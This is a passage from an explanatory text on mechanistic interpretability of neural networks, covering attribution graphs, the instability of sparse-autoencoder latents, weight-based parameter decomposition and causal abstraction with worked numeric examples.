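Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening on the original model after they had labelled and grouped the latents. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on Texas. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

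They also made a graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a California group where the Texas group had been. When they inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group in the Dallas sentence, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, although some that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

The inhibition results are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers pushed latents to negative values, which they never take in normal operation, rather than just switching them off. As with the transistors that Jonas and Kording forced to stay on, some of the effects may come from the intervention itself. The experiments also hold earlier layers fixed in a way that guarantees some of the effects on other latents will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final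 answer. The swap is the best evidence, because latents identified with one sentence yielded a specific and correct prediction about another. It shows that the model can get from a state to its capital this way, but not how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut.

A network's operations can be very different from the ones people would list. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't seem to add 36 and 59 by adding the columns and carrying a digit. Some latents work out the approximate size of the sum while others work out its last digit, and the two results combine to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, as if both ended in 6, but the model answered 91. So the graph predicted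 which part of the answer would change, though not always the exact digit.

### How often the method works

By their own judgement, Lindsey and colleagues gained "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The examples they published come from this quarter, and they say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The other three quarters don't show that the network has no working parts. One known cause of failure is that the graphs take the attention shares as given, so they show what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. In the sentence about Ada Brindlewick, the graph would leave out the most interesting step, in which the model finds the earlier "Ada". Ameisen and colleagues point to the same gap in a prompt that asks for an acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National"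 has little influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software that lets other researchers draw attribution graphs for models with public weights. They can now check the method on models that Anthropic didn't choose, but the results still depend on the quality of the latents.

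### What the latents leave out

The first problem is reconstruction error. When researchers replaced a set of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues cite this result and a similar one for GPT-2 small. That model's performance fell by 10 per cent with a dictionary trained on text for the task and by 40 per cent with one trained on general text. Much of the error can be predicted from the original activations, so it isn't just noise.

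A larger dictionary reduces the error, but at some point the dictionary stops helping us understand the network. In the extreme case, it would have one latent for every text and be a list of texts.

The latents researchers find also depend on the text they train the dictionary on. For instance, dictionaries trained on conversations tend to have a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on general text tend not to. This is a problem for the view that latents are parts of the network, because the network is the same in both cases.

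### Larger dictionaries have different units

Researchers noticed early on that latents divide as a dictionary grows, and they call this *feature splitting*. One small dictionary had a single latent for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one for the letters, one for the digits and one for encoded text.

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only add detail to smaller ones, as dividing a tissue into cells does. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent was supplying information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the latent was mostly repeating something already there. They could usually tell the two kinds apart by how closely a latent's direction matched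 any in the smaller dictionary. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary had no counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

Some of the other latents seemed to combine several old ones instead of being finer versions of them. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training penalises activity, so it favours the larger dictionary, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. The same could happen with our two neurons. A fourth latent for "French and money together" would reconstruct that combination exactly, with one active latent instead of two.

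To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder to describe each of the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary as a sum of about four simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into components that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. A language model given descriptions of a direction's components picked out the right direction from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the simpler directions accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the originals, so most of the originals probably contain something that the components don't capture.

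Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of pieces that can't be divided further. The smaller dictionaries were incomplete and many latents in the larger ones could be divided, so they conclude that no dictionary size gives canonical units. They don't know whether such units exist. (Whether any decomposition could be unique in principle is a separate question.)

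### Different seeds, different units

The latents also depend on chance. An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers, and a setting called the seed determines which ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired the latents of the two dictionaries to make partners as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same partner.

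Dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 latents. Dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30 per cent. Among nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35 per cent of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but many had a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Someone who trained a single autoencoder could therefore miss interpretable latents without knowing it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features that the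 network really uses.

### The defence, and where it stands in 2026

Defenders can say that they never needed a unique list of features. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells but warn against taking the comparison too literally, since it is still unclear exactly what a feature is. They think the best way to judge a method is by what researchers discover with it, as with a microscope. Leask and colleagues also consider sparse autoencoders useful, and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

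Feature splitting matters less in an attribution graph than in a dictionary, because researchers regroup the latents. In the acronym example, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different forms. All three helped produce the letter D, so Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one unit, and having one latent or ten would have made little difference. But they found no automatic method that could do all the grouping they needed. If a person chooses the groups for one prompt, the explanation depends on that person's judgement, and researchers must use interventions to show that the judgement was good.

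Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the effect of seeds in more detail. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared. About 52 per cent of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent of them. (These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the later study used a looser rule that compared only decoder directions.) Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity.

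Although the unstable latents differed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the activations. If twenty features all lie in one plane, different dictionaries may recover the same plane but divide it into different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 crowded into a plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding can cause the instability, but not that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

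They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The latents could still score high for interpretability, but few were stable. A plausible description of a latent is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned anything corresponding to it, and stability is a better test. Researchers can also select for stability. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the latents that reappeared most often, and the reconstructions were about as good as before.

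This weakens Paulo and Belrose's result more than Leask and colleagues'. Every run at a given size could combine colour and shape in the same way, and the latent for blue squares would then be perfectly stable even if the network didn't use it as a unit.

After evaluating hundreds of dictionaries, Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that the latents contributing most are harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. An average interpretability score can hide this because it counts every latent equally, though some are far more active than others. In the typical dictionary in their study, the ten latents that were active most often supplied 7.8 per cent of all activity on an input, and in some dictionaries they supplied over 30 per cent. Stable latents could still be easier to interpret on average, with a few very active ones as exceptions. Those exceptions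 would be a serious problem for a graph, since the most active latents often have the largest arrows.

Zhang and Wang still want a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, but only relative to a level of detail that the researcher has chosen. They have given up hope of finding the right level in the network itself. By 2026, these researchers were still trying to improve dictionaries and work out which latents to trust, but they weren't claiming that training a dictionary reveals the network's parts. Others now divide the weights instead, because the weights do the computing and a dictionary divides only the activations.

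### Does an account of one answer explain the network?

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) object to the use of separate methods to answer separate questions in research on explaining AI, which they call a divide-and-conquer strategy. For example, LIME estimates which features of an input mattered most for one decision, and other methods find what would have to change to get a different decision. Kästner and Crook accept that these methods are useful, but say that their results don't add up to an understanding of how the whole system works, or allow us to predict what it will do in new situations.

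One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label shows that it affected the classification, but not why. Researchers who studied CLIP's insides found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and would have allowed them to predict it.

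Kästner and Crook recommend taking a network apart, provided that researchers also localize operations and put the pieces back together, as biologists do. Their model case is a group of neurons that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how early layers detect simple lines and later ones combine them into curves. They tested the curve detectors with artificial images to check that the neurons weren't just recognising particular curved objects. Then one of them set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of how the original worked, and the new network responded to images in much the same way. This is a better recomposition than the simulated microprocessor, which copied every connection and so didn't test anyone's understanding. But it covers only about 50,000 weights in the first five layers of one network.

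Attribution graphs partly provide what Kästner and Crook ask for. They show how latents act on one another, which LIME doesn't, and researchers check them by intervening on the model. The swap from Texas to California also shows that we can learn something about one sentence from an account of another. But each graph explains only one response. The error terms and attention shares change with every prompt, so a thousand graphs might be a thousand separate explanations, which is close to Kästner and Crook's original complaint.

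Ameisen and colleagues tried to get a more general picture by calculating the weight between each pair of latents directly, without a prompt. Millions of latents share the same vectors, so interference connects nearly all of them, including many that are never active together. The strongest connections of a latent that makes the model more likely to name a game included many that made no sense. Giving more weight to pairs that are often active together made the connections easier to interpret, but some extremely small weights then came out as strong connections, so the picture depended heavily on which latents happened to be active together in the sample of text. The researchers had more success when they considered only the latents involved in adding small numbers. They could follow the same operations from one problem to the next, but this gave a general account of only one of the model's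 many skills.

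## Can a network's weights be split into working parts?

Some researchers try to split a network's weights, which do the computing, instead of its activations. If each piece did one job, it would be a part, made up of particular numbers in the model's files, and its operation would be how it changes its input. One method might then find parts and operations together, whereas cell biologists had to match organelles with reactions that other people had discovered.

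A transcoder also yields candidate operations, but it is a separate network with a different architecture, so it may reproduce a layer's outputs using different operations from the layer's own. Splitting the weights into pieces that add up to the originals keeps the original architecture.

### Two ways to cut up a matrix

Most of a transformer's weights belong to matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) turns (x, y) into (3x + y, x + 3y). Suppose this matrix only receives multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1).

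The obvious way to divide it is into its four entries, but then both kinds of input need all four pieces. The same matrix is also the sum of two pieces:

[[3, 1], [1, 3]] = 2(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

A piece of the form uvᵀ reads how much of the direction v the input contains and writes that amount of u. We find the amount by multiplying the input by v, number by number, and adding the results. For the input (1, 1), the first piece reads 1 + 1 = 2 and writes 2 × 2 × (1, 1) = (4, 4). The second reads 1 − 1 = 0 and writes (0, 0).

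| Input | Output of the matrix | From the first piece | From the second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

Each kind of input now uses one piece, and we could remove the other without changing the output.

The best way to split the matrix depends on its inputs. If they were always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the network would need both of these pieces every time, and splitting the matrix into its columns, as (3, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ + (1, 3)(0, 1)ᵀ, would be better. So to find the pieces, researchers have to run the network on text as well as study its weights. And if the network uses superposition, a matrix may contain more useful pieces than it has rows or columns, which the standard mathematical ways of splitting a matrix can't find.

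### From whole copies to small pieces

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each of their components was a complete set of weights for the network, and the components had to add up to the original weights. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered and kept the k highest-scoring ones. It then trained those to reproduce the network's output on their own.

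Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) describe three problems with this in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Each component is as large as the network, so the components take up too much memory. Ten thousand components for a network with 28 million weights would need 280 billion numbers. Researchers must also choose k in advance, although they usually don't know how many components an input uses. Finally, gradients are often a poor guide to what removing a component would do.

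Their stochastic method, published in June 2025, splits each matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while one piece of it needs 1,536 numbers. Instead of using a k, the method trains small networks to predict a *causal importance* between 0 and 1 for every piece on every input. During training, it removes pieces at random, wholly or partly, as far as their importance allows, and adjusts everything so that the output stays the same. A penalty pushes the importance values towards zero, so a piece should keep a high value only if the network needs it.

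Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered the mechanisms in all of them, including two networks that the older method could hardly handle. This shows that the method can find such mechanisms where they exist, but not that a language model contains any.

### Removing pieces in any combination

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a complete language model. They set four requirements:

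- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- As few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
- The pieces that matter give the right output by themselves, and also in combination with any selection of the others.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

Without the third requirement, we could invent a separate piece for every input. In the matrix example, 2(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ gives the right output for (1, 1), and (3, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ gives the right output for (1, 0). We could add a piece for every other input, and a last piece to make the sum equal the original matrix. Each input would then need only one piece, but together the pieces would only list inputs and outputs, which explains nothing. The third requirement rules this out because the piece for (1, 1), if left in place, adds (2, 2) to the correct output for (1, 0), changing it from (3, 1) to (5, 3).

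A test for unneeded pieces has to remove them in different combinations, as well as all at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important.

The third requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces accounts for the output on one text and another set accounts for the output on a second text, the two sets together must still give the right output for both. This addresses the worry that a thousand attribution graphs might be a thousand separate explanations.

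To test the requirement, the method multiplies every piece by a number called a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here g is the piece's importance and r can be anything from 0 to 1. The piece always stays whole if g is 1, at least 40 per cent of it stays if g is 0.4, and any amount of it can be removed if g is 0. The importance values, and so the masks, can differ from one word of a text to the next.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

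| Term | What it penalises | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Random ablation | Changes in the model's predictions when r is random | Removal in any combination |
| Adversarial ablation | Changes in the predictions when a search picks the most harmful values of r | Removal in any combination |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all pieces and positions in the text | Few pieces for each input |
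| Frequency | An extra charge for pieces that matter often | Simplicity |
| Remainder | The squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces | Adding up to the original |

The method treats any remaining difference from the original weights as an extra piece for each matrix. This piece has an importance of zero, so it must always be removable. In the importance term, the exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. By the end, a piece with an importance of 0.5 adds 0.76 to the term and a piece with an importance of 1 adds 1, so the term nearly counts the pieces.

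The search is necessary because random ablations rarely produce the worst case. For example, a network might have 1,000 unneeded pieces, of which 500 each raise a word's score by 0.01 and 500 each lower it by 0.01. If we toss a coin to decide whether to remove each piece, the score will typically change by about 0.16. If we remove only the 500 that lower it, the score rises by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the search, a search run afterwards could find ablations that made the model's output worse than random.

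The frequency term discourages pieces that do two unrelated jobs. Suppose one piece does two jobs, each at four positions in a batch of text. The importance term is 8 for this piece, the same as the total for two separate pieces that matter four times each. The frequency term for a piece that matters n times is n log₂(1 + n), which gives 25.4 for the combined piece and a total of 18.6 for the two separate ones, so training favours splitting the combined piece. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

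### The pieces of a small language model

The model they took apart has four layers and 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small. They left out the matrices that turn words into vectors and back, and allotted 38,912 pieces to the other 24 matrices. Only about 10,000 ended up in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at any one position in a text.

A language model's loss is lower when it gives more probability to the words that actually come next. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the original model's loss with the loss after various ablations. They also worked out how far through its training the original model had reached the same loss:

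| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces in place | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random ablation | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Under ablation, the decomposed model performs at best as well as the original did after 27 per cent of its training. This figure makes the decline look worse than the losses do, because models improve slowly towards the end of training. But even the rise in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 means that the model typically gives the correct next word about 27 per cent less probability than the original does. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the large dictionary for GPT-4 replaced activations in just one layer, yet performance fell to the level expected after only about 10 per cent of training. They say the comparison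 is rough, since it assumes that both models were trained about equally efficiently.

The method seems to avoid feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the main run's, and each time the model used between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count is stricter than the one that gave 10,000.) The transcoders they trained for comparison used more latents whenever more were available. The pieces were also about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder latents, once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. They measured interpretability by asking a language model to pick out the one text in which a piece was inactive from several in which it was active.

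The number of pieces in use stays the same across random seeds, but the pieces themselves depend heavily on the seed. Bushnaq and colleagues compared runs with different seeds, scoring identical directions as 1 and perpendicular ones as 0. The closest matches averaged 0.52 for the directions that pieces read and 0.48 for those they write, up from 0.13 before training. Transcoders with their usual training scored 0.81, and cross-layer ones 0.61. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they care more about faithfulness than about agreement between runs. They may be right, but then they can't use agreement between runs as evidence that they have found the network's own parts.

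### One operation across several heads

In the example of Ada Brindlewick, we supposed that a single attention head might copy the previous word. One of the six heads in this model's second layer puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous word, but several others also attend to it a good deal.

A head calculates its attention shares from scores. One matrix turns the vector at the current position into a "query", another turns the vector at an earlier position into a "key", and the score depends on how well the two match. When both matrices are written as sums of pieces, each score is a sum of contributions, one for every pair of a query piece and a key piece. In this layer, the model uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, giving 720 pairs.

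One of these pairs accounts for much of the attention to recent words. Both of its pieces matter at nearly every position, and together they raise the scores of nearby words in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent words fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query pieces had no visible effect on it. So in this model the operation belongs to a pair of pieces that spans several heads, and assigning it to the strongest head would miss part of it. There is weaker evidence that the heads pick up different information about the previous word, which could explain why the operation is spread across them.

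The same query piece also works with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This second pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary from head to head. So one piece can take part in two operations, each of which needs two pieces. At least for attention, finding parts and operations seems to take more than one step, because researchers who have found the pieces still have to work out which ones act together.

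Other operations are less spread out. One pair, mainly in one head and less so in another, links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it". The pair sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence, so it doesn't exactly match anything in English grammar.

### Six pieces or 150

In a sentence about a princess who lost her crown, the model predicts "her" after "lost" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues used two methods to look for the parts of the model that produce this prediction.

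First they looked for a small set of pieces that would still predict "her" with every other piece removed. A set of six raised the probability of "her" to 0.895. Four of them carry to the next position the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. But when they used a search to choose which of the remaining pieces to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005.

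They then found a set of 150 pieces that could withstand such a search. With these in place, the worst selection of the others still left a probability of 0.443. The six pieces are enough to favour "her", but they do not suppress other pieces that favour different words.

Benchmarks for explanations of neural networks, such as *MIB*, commonly ablate everything outside the explanation together. The six pieces would do very well on such a test. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published accounts of language models are too simple for this reason. Still, identifying the six pieces does answer the narrower question of what is enough to produce the word. They even predict "her" when the sentence is about a lady instead of a princess.

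### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece has a known role, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found several pieces in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They replaced the direction that one of these pieces writes with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

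Bushnaq and colleagues compared their hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to the weights. With only 10 training examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change than the hand edit in the text around emoticons but more in text generally. With 947 examples, it caused less in both. They call their experiment preliminary and say they chose emoticons because the model had suitable pieces for them.

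The edit is good evidence about when the piece is active, since changing the piece mostly affected emoticons. It is weaker evidence about what the piece contributed before the edit, because the researchers overwrote the direction it originally wrote. Successful edits to facts have the same weakness.

### How serious are the failures?

The decomposition is meant to withstand the removal of unneeded pieces in any combination, but it does so only against a short search. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's as the search continued:

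| Steps of search | Difference from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 1.4 |
| 80 | 3.8 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave each of its 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would differ by at most 10.8 on this scale, so the predictions after 160 steps are far worse than guessing at random.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. In the example with 1,000 pieces, no single piece has any real effect on the score, but a search that picks exactly the right 500 can change it a lot. A good decomposition could still fail in this way. They suggest requiring only that it be robust to the ablations researchers are likely to make, but admit that they don't know how much robustness is enough.

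Their reply is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't show that harmless noise caused this failure. The search had to use the same values of r for all 128 texts in a batch so that it couldn't exploit the noise in one text. When one set of values ruins the predictions for a whole batch, the cause looks more like a flaw in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the decomposition much more robust.

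The comparison with transcoders is also mixed. When each method was trained in its usual way, the pieces reproduced the model's behaviour better than transcoders did for the same number of active units. But transcoders are usually trained to match each layer's output, while the pieces are trained to match the model's final predictions. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions too, the pieces no longer had a clear lead. In one test, transcoders that received the original model's activations raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the pieces.

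The transcoders did well only under the conditions they had trained in. When they received activations already altered by transcoders in earlier layers, the increase was about 3, while for the pieces it stayed between 0.32 and 0.42. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the transcoders had learned to make up for particular errors instead of reproducing what each layer does. This seems the best explanation, and it is a good reason to prefer the pieces for studying how the network works, even where a transcoder predicts more accurately.

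The pieces also leave out part of the computation. Between the matrices, a neuron adds up contributions from many pieces and applies its function to the total. Suppose the neuron turns negative totals into zero. A piece that contributes 2 then produces an output of 2 by itself, but an output of 0 when another piece contributes −3. To explain a layer, researchers therefore have to know how its pieces combine as well as what each one reads and writes. A crude first measurement by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests that many pairs of pieces interact little.

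It is also unclear whether the method will work on much larger models. The network that predicts the importance values is itself a transformer. Judging by its dimensions, it has more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

### Useful weights and interference

The reply about noise assumes that networks contain connections they don't really use. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they replaced its neurons with transcoder latents and calculated the direct weights between tokens, positions, latents and predictions, about 331 million in all. These connections all pass through vectors of only 256 numbers, so a useful weight between two units may create interference between others.

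For example, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any prediction favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the network cancel most of that weight's effect.

The researchers gave each weight two scores. Its *effectiveness* is how much it changes the predicted probabilities, and its *helpfulness* is how much the loss rises without it. A weight with negative helpfulness makes the predictions worse. If a weight adds an amount a to the score of a single token that has probability p, its effectiveness on that text is roughly

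½ a² p(1 − p)

A weight that adds 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.00045, while one that adds 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, more than 200 times as much. So a large weight may have little effect if it favours a token that the rest of the network makes very unlikely. When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

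Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a weight's size was an unreliable guide to whether it helped. In one latent for Chinese text, the largest weights were the useful ones, but in a latent for word endings in European languages, the largest favoured Arabic characters. Effectiveness was a better guide, since the most effective weights were mostly helpful, though some were harmful. Measuring helpfulness directly takes much more text, because a typical weight improves some predictions and worsens others.

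Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.1. This suggests that most of the direct weights are unnecessary, but the researchers removed them all at once. That is the weaker kind of test, which the six pieces for "her" also passed. Even after the larger cut, about 50 million weights remain, 17 times the number of parameters in the original network. The researchers think a better set of units than transcoder latents might need fewer weights.

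## When does an algorithm match a network, and is the match unique?

Researchers who split up a network's weights start with parts and then look for operations. Researchers can also start with a list of operations, such as the three steps for completing "Ada Brindlewick", and search the network for parts that perform them. To do that, they need to know what counts as a match. For Kaplan and Craver, a model's variables must correspond to components, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations. The theory of causal abstraction turns this requirement into a checkable equation. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied the theory to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

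### What a match requires

The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables, each with a rule for computing it from others. To match them, we need a map that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state a condition that amounts to

map(network after a change) = algorithm after the corresponding change

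for every change we allow. In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, no neuron belongs to two groups, and some neurons belong to none.

The usual change is an *interchange intervention*, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base, but gives one variable the value it would have on the source. Then the researcher runs the network on the base, but replaces the activations that the map assigns to that variable with their values from a run on the source. The network passes the trial if its output matches the algorithm's. This is activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the exact output. A network that passes only some trials may still match the algorithm approximately, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures how closely by the share of trials passed, called interchange intervention accuracy.

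### Two ways to add three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. A variant of the example shows that a match need not be unique.

Suppose the three neurons in a network's middle layer hold the inputs a, b and c, and its output neuron adds them up. Algorithm 1 computes S = a + b and then adds c. Algorithm 2 computes T = b + c and then adds a. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (4, 5, 7).

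- Swapping in S: on the source, S is 9. The base still supplies c = 3, so algorithm 1 predicts 12. In the network, we copy the first two neurons from the source, which gives 4, 5 and 3. The output is 12.
- Swapping in T: on the source, T is 12. The base still supplies a = 1, so algorithm 2 predicts 13. We copy the last two neurons, which gives 1, 5 and 7. The output is 13.

The network passes both tests, and would pass them for any other choice of numbers, so two functional decompositions fit one structure.

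Other networks pass only one of the tests. For example, a network whose middle layer has two neurons, holding a + b and c, matches algorithm 1, but no map can make it match algorithm 2. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both set the two neurons to 3 and 3. If we then swap in T from the same source for both inputs, algorithm 2 predicts 13 for the first and 14 for the second, but the network must give the same answer for both because its middle layer is in the same state.

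| What the middle layer holds | Algorithm 1 (S = a + b) | Algorithm 2 (T = b + c) |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | Match | Match |
| a + b and c | Match | No match |
| a and b + c | No match | Match |

The output neuron of the three-neuron network adds all three numbers at once, so no neuron holds a + b or b + c. Each algorithm correctly predicts what happens when we replace a particular pair of neurons. It is wrong only if we also take it to describe the order of the additions.

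### Variables spread over several neurons

A variable in a trained network seldom has its own dedicated neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a psychology task in which someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. The correct answer is "yes" for two circles followed by two squares, because the objects match in both pairs, and "no" for a circle and a star followed by two squares. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

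One can build a network by hand that matches this algorithm neuron by neuron. For the first pair, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero. Their outputs are equal only when the two objects are the same, so equal outputs correspond to the algorithm's verdict that the first pair matches. But when Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the task, they could not find groups of neurons that corresponded to the two verdicts. They found a match only after rotating the activations, that is, describing them by new directions instead of by single neurons.

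A simple case shows why this can help. Suppose two neurons hold p + q and p − q. With p = 1 and q = 2, their activations are 3 and −1. Neither neuron holds p alone, but half the sum of their activations is p. To change p to 5, we convert the activations to p and q, make the change, and convert back to get 7 and 3. Geiger's group used distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation to make as many interchange interventions as possible succeed. Because this method uses the algorithm's predictions to construct the map, we need to know how easily a map can fit an algorithm that the network doesn't use.

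### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

First they worked from parts to operations. They listed every circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They ran each one with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they tried to interpret every neuron in each of these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, 45,543 in total.

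Then they worked from operations to parts. They took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

A single neuron can have several readings, each consistent with everything it does. Suppose a neuron has two binary inputs and its activation is the number of inputs that are 1, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we call every activation above 0.5 "on", and an AND gate if we raise the threshold to 1.5.

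Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Under 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates. Large models learn many tasks, which may limit the explanations that fit them, but they are also much bigger. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone, and each makes a circuit for the whole network when joined to the intact earlier layers.

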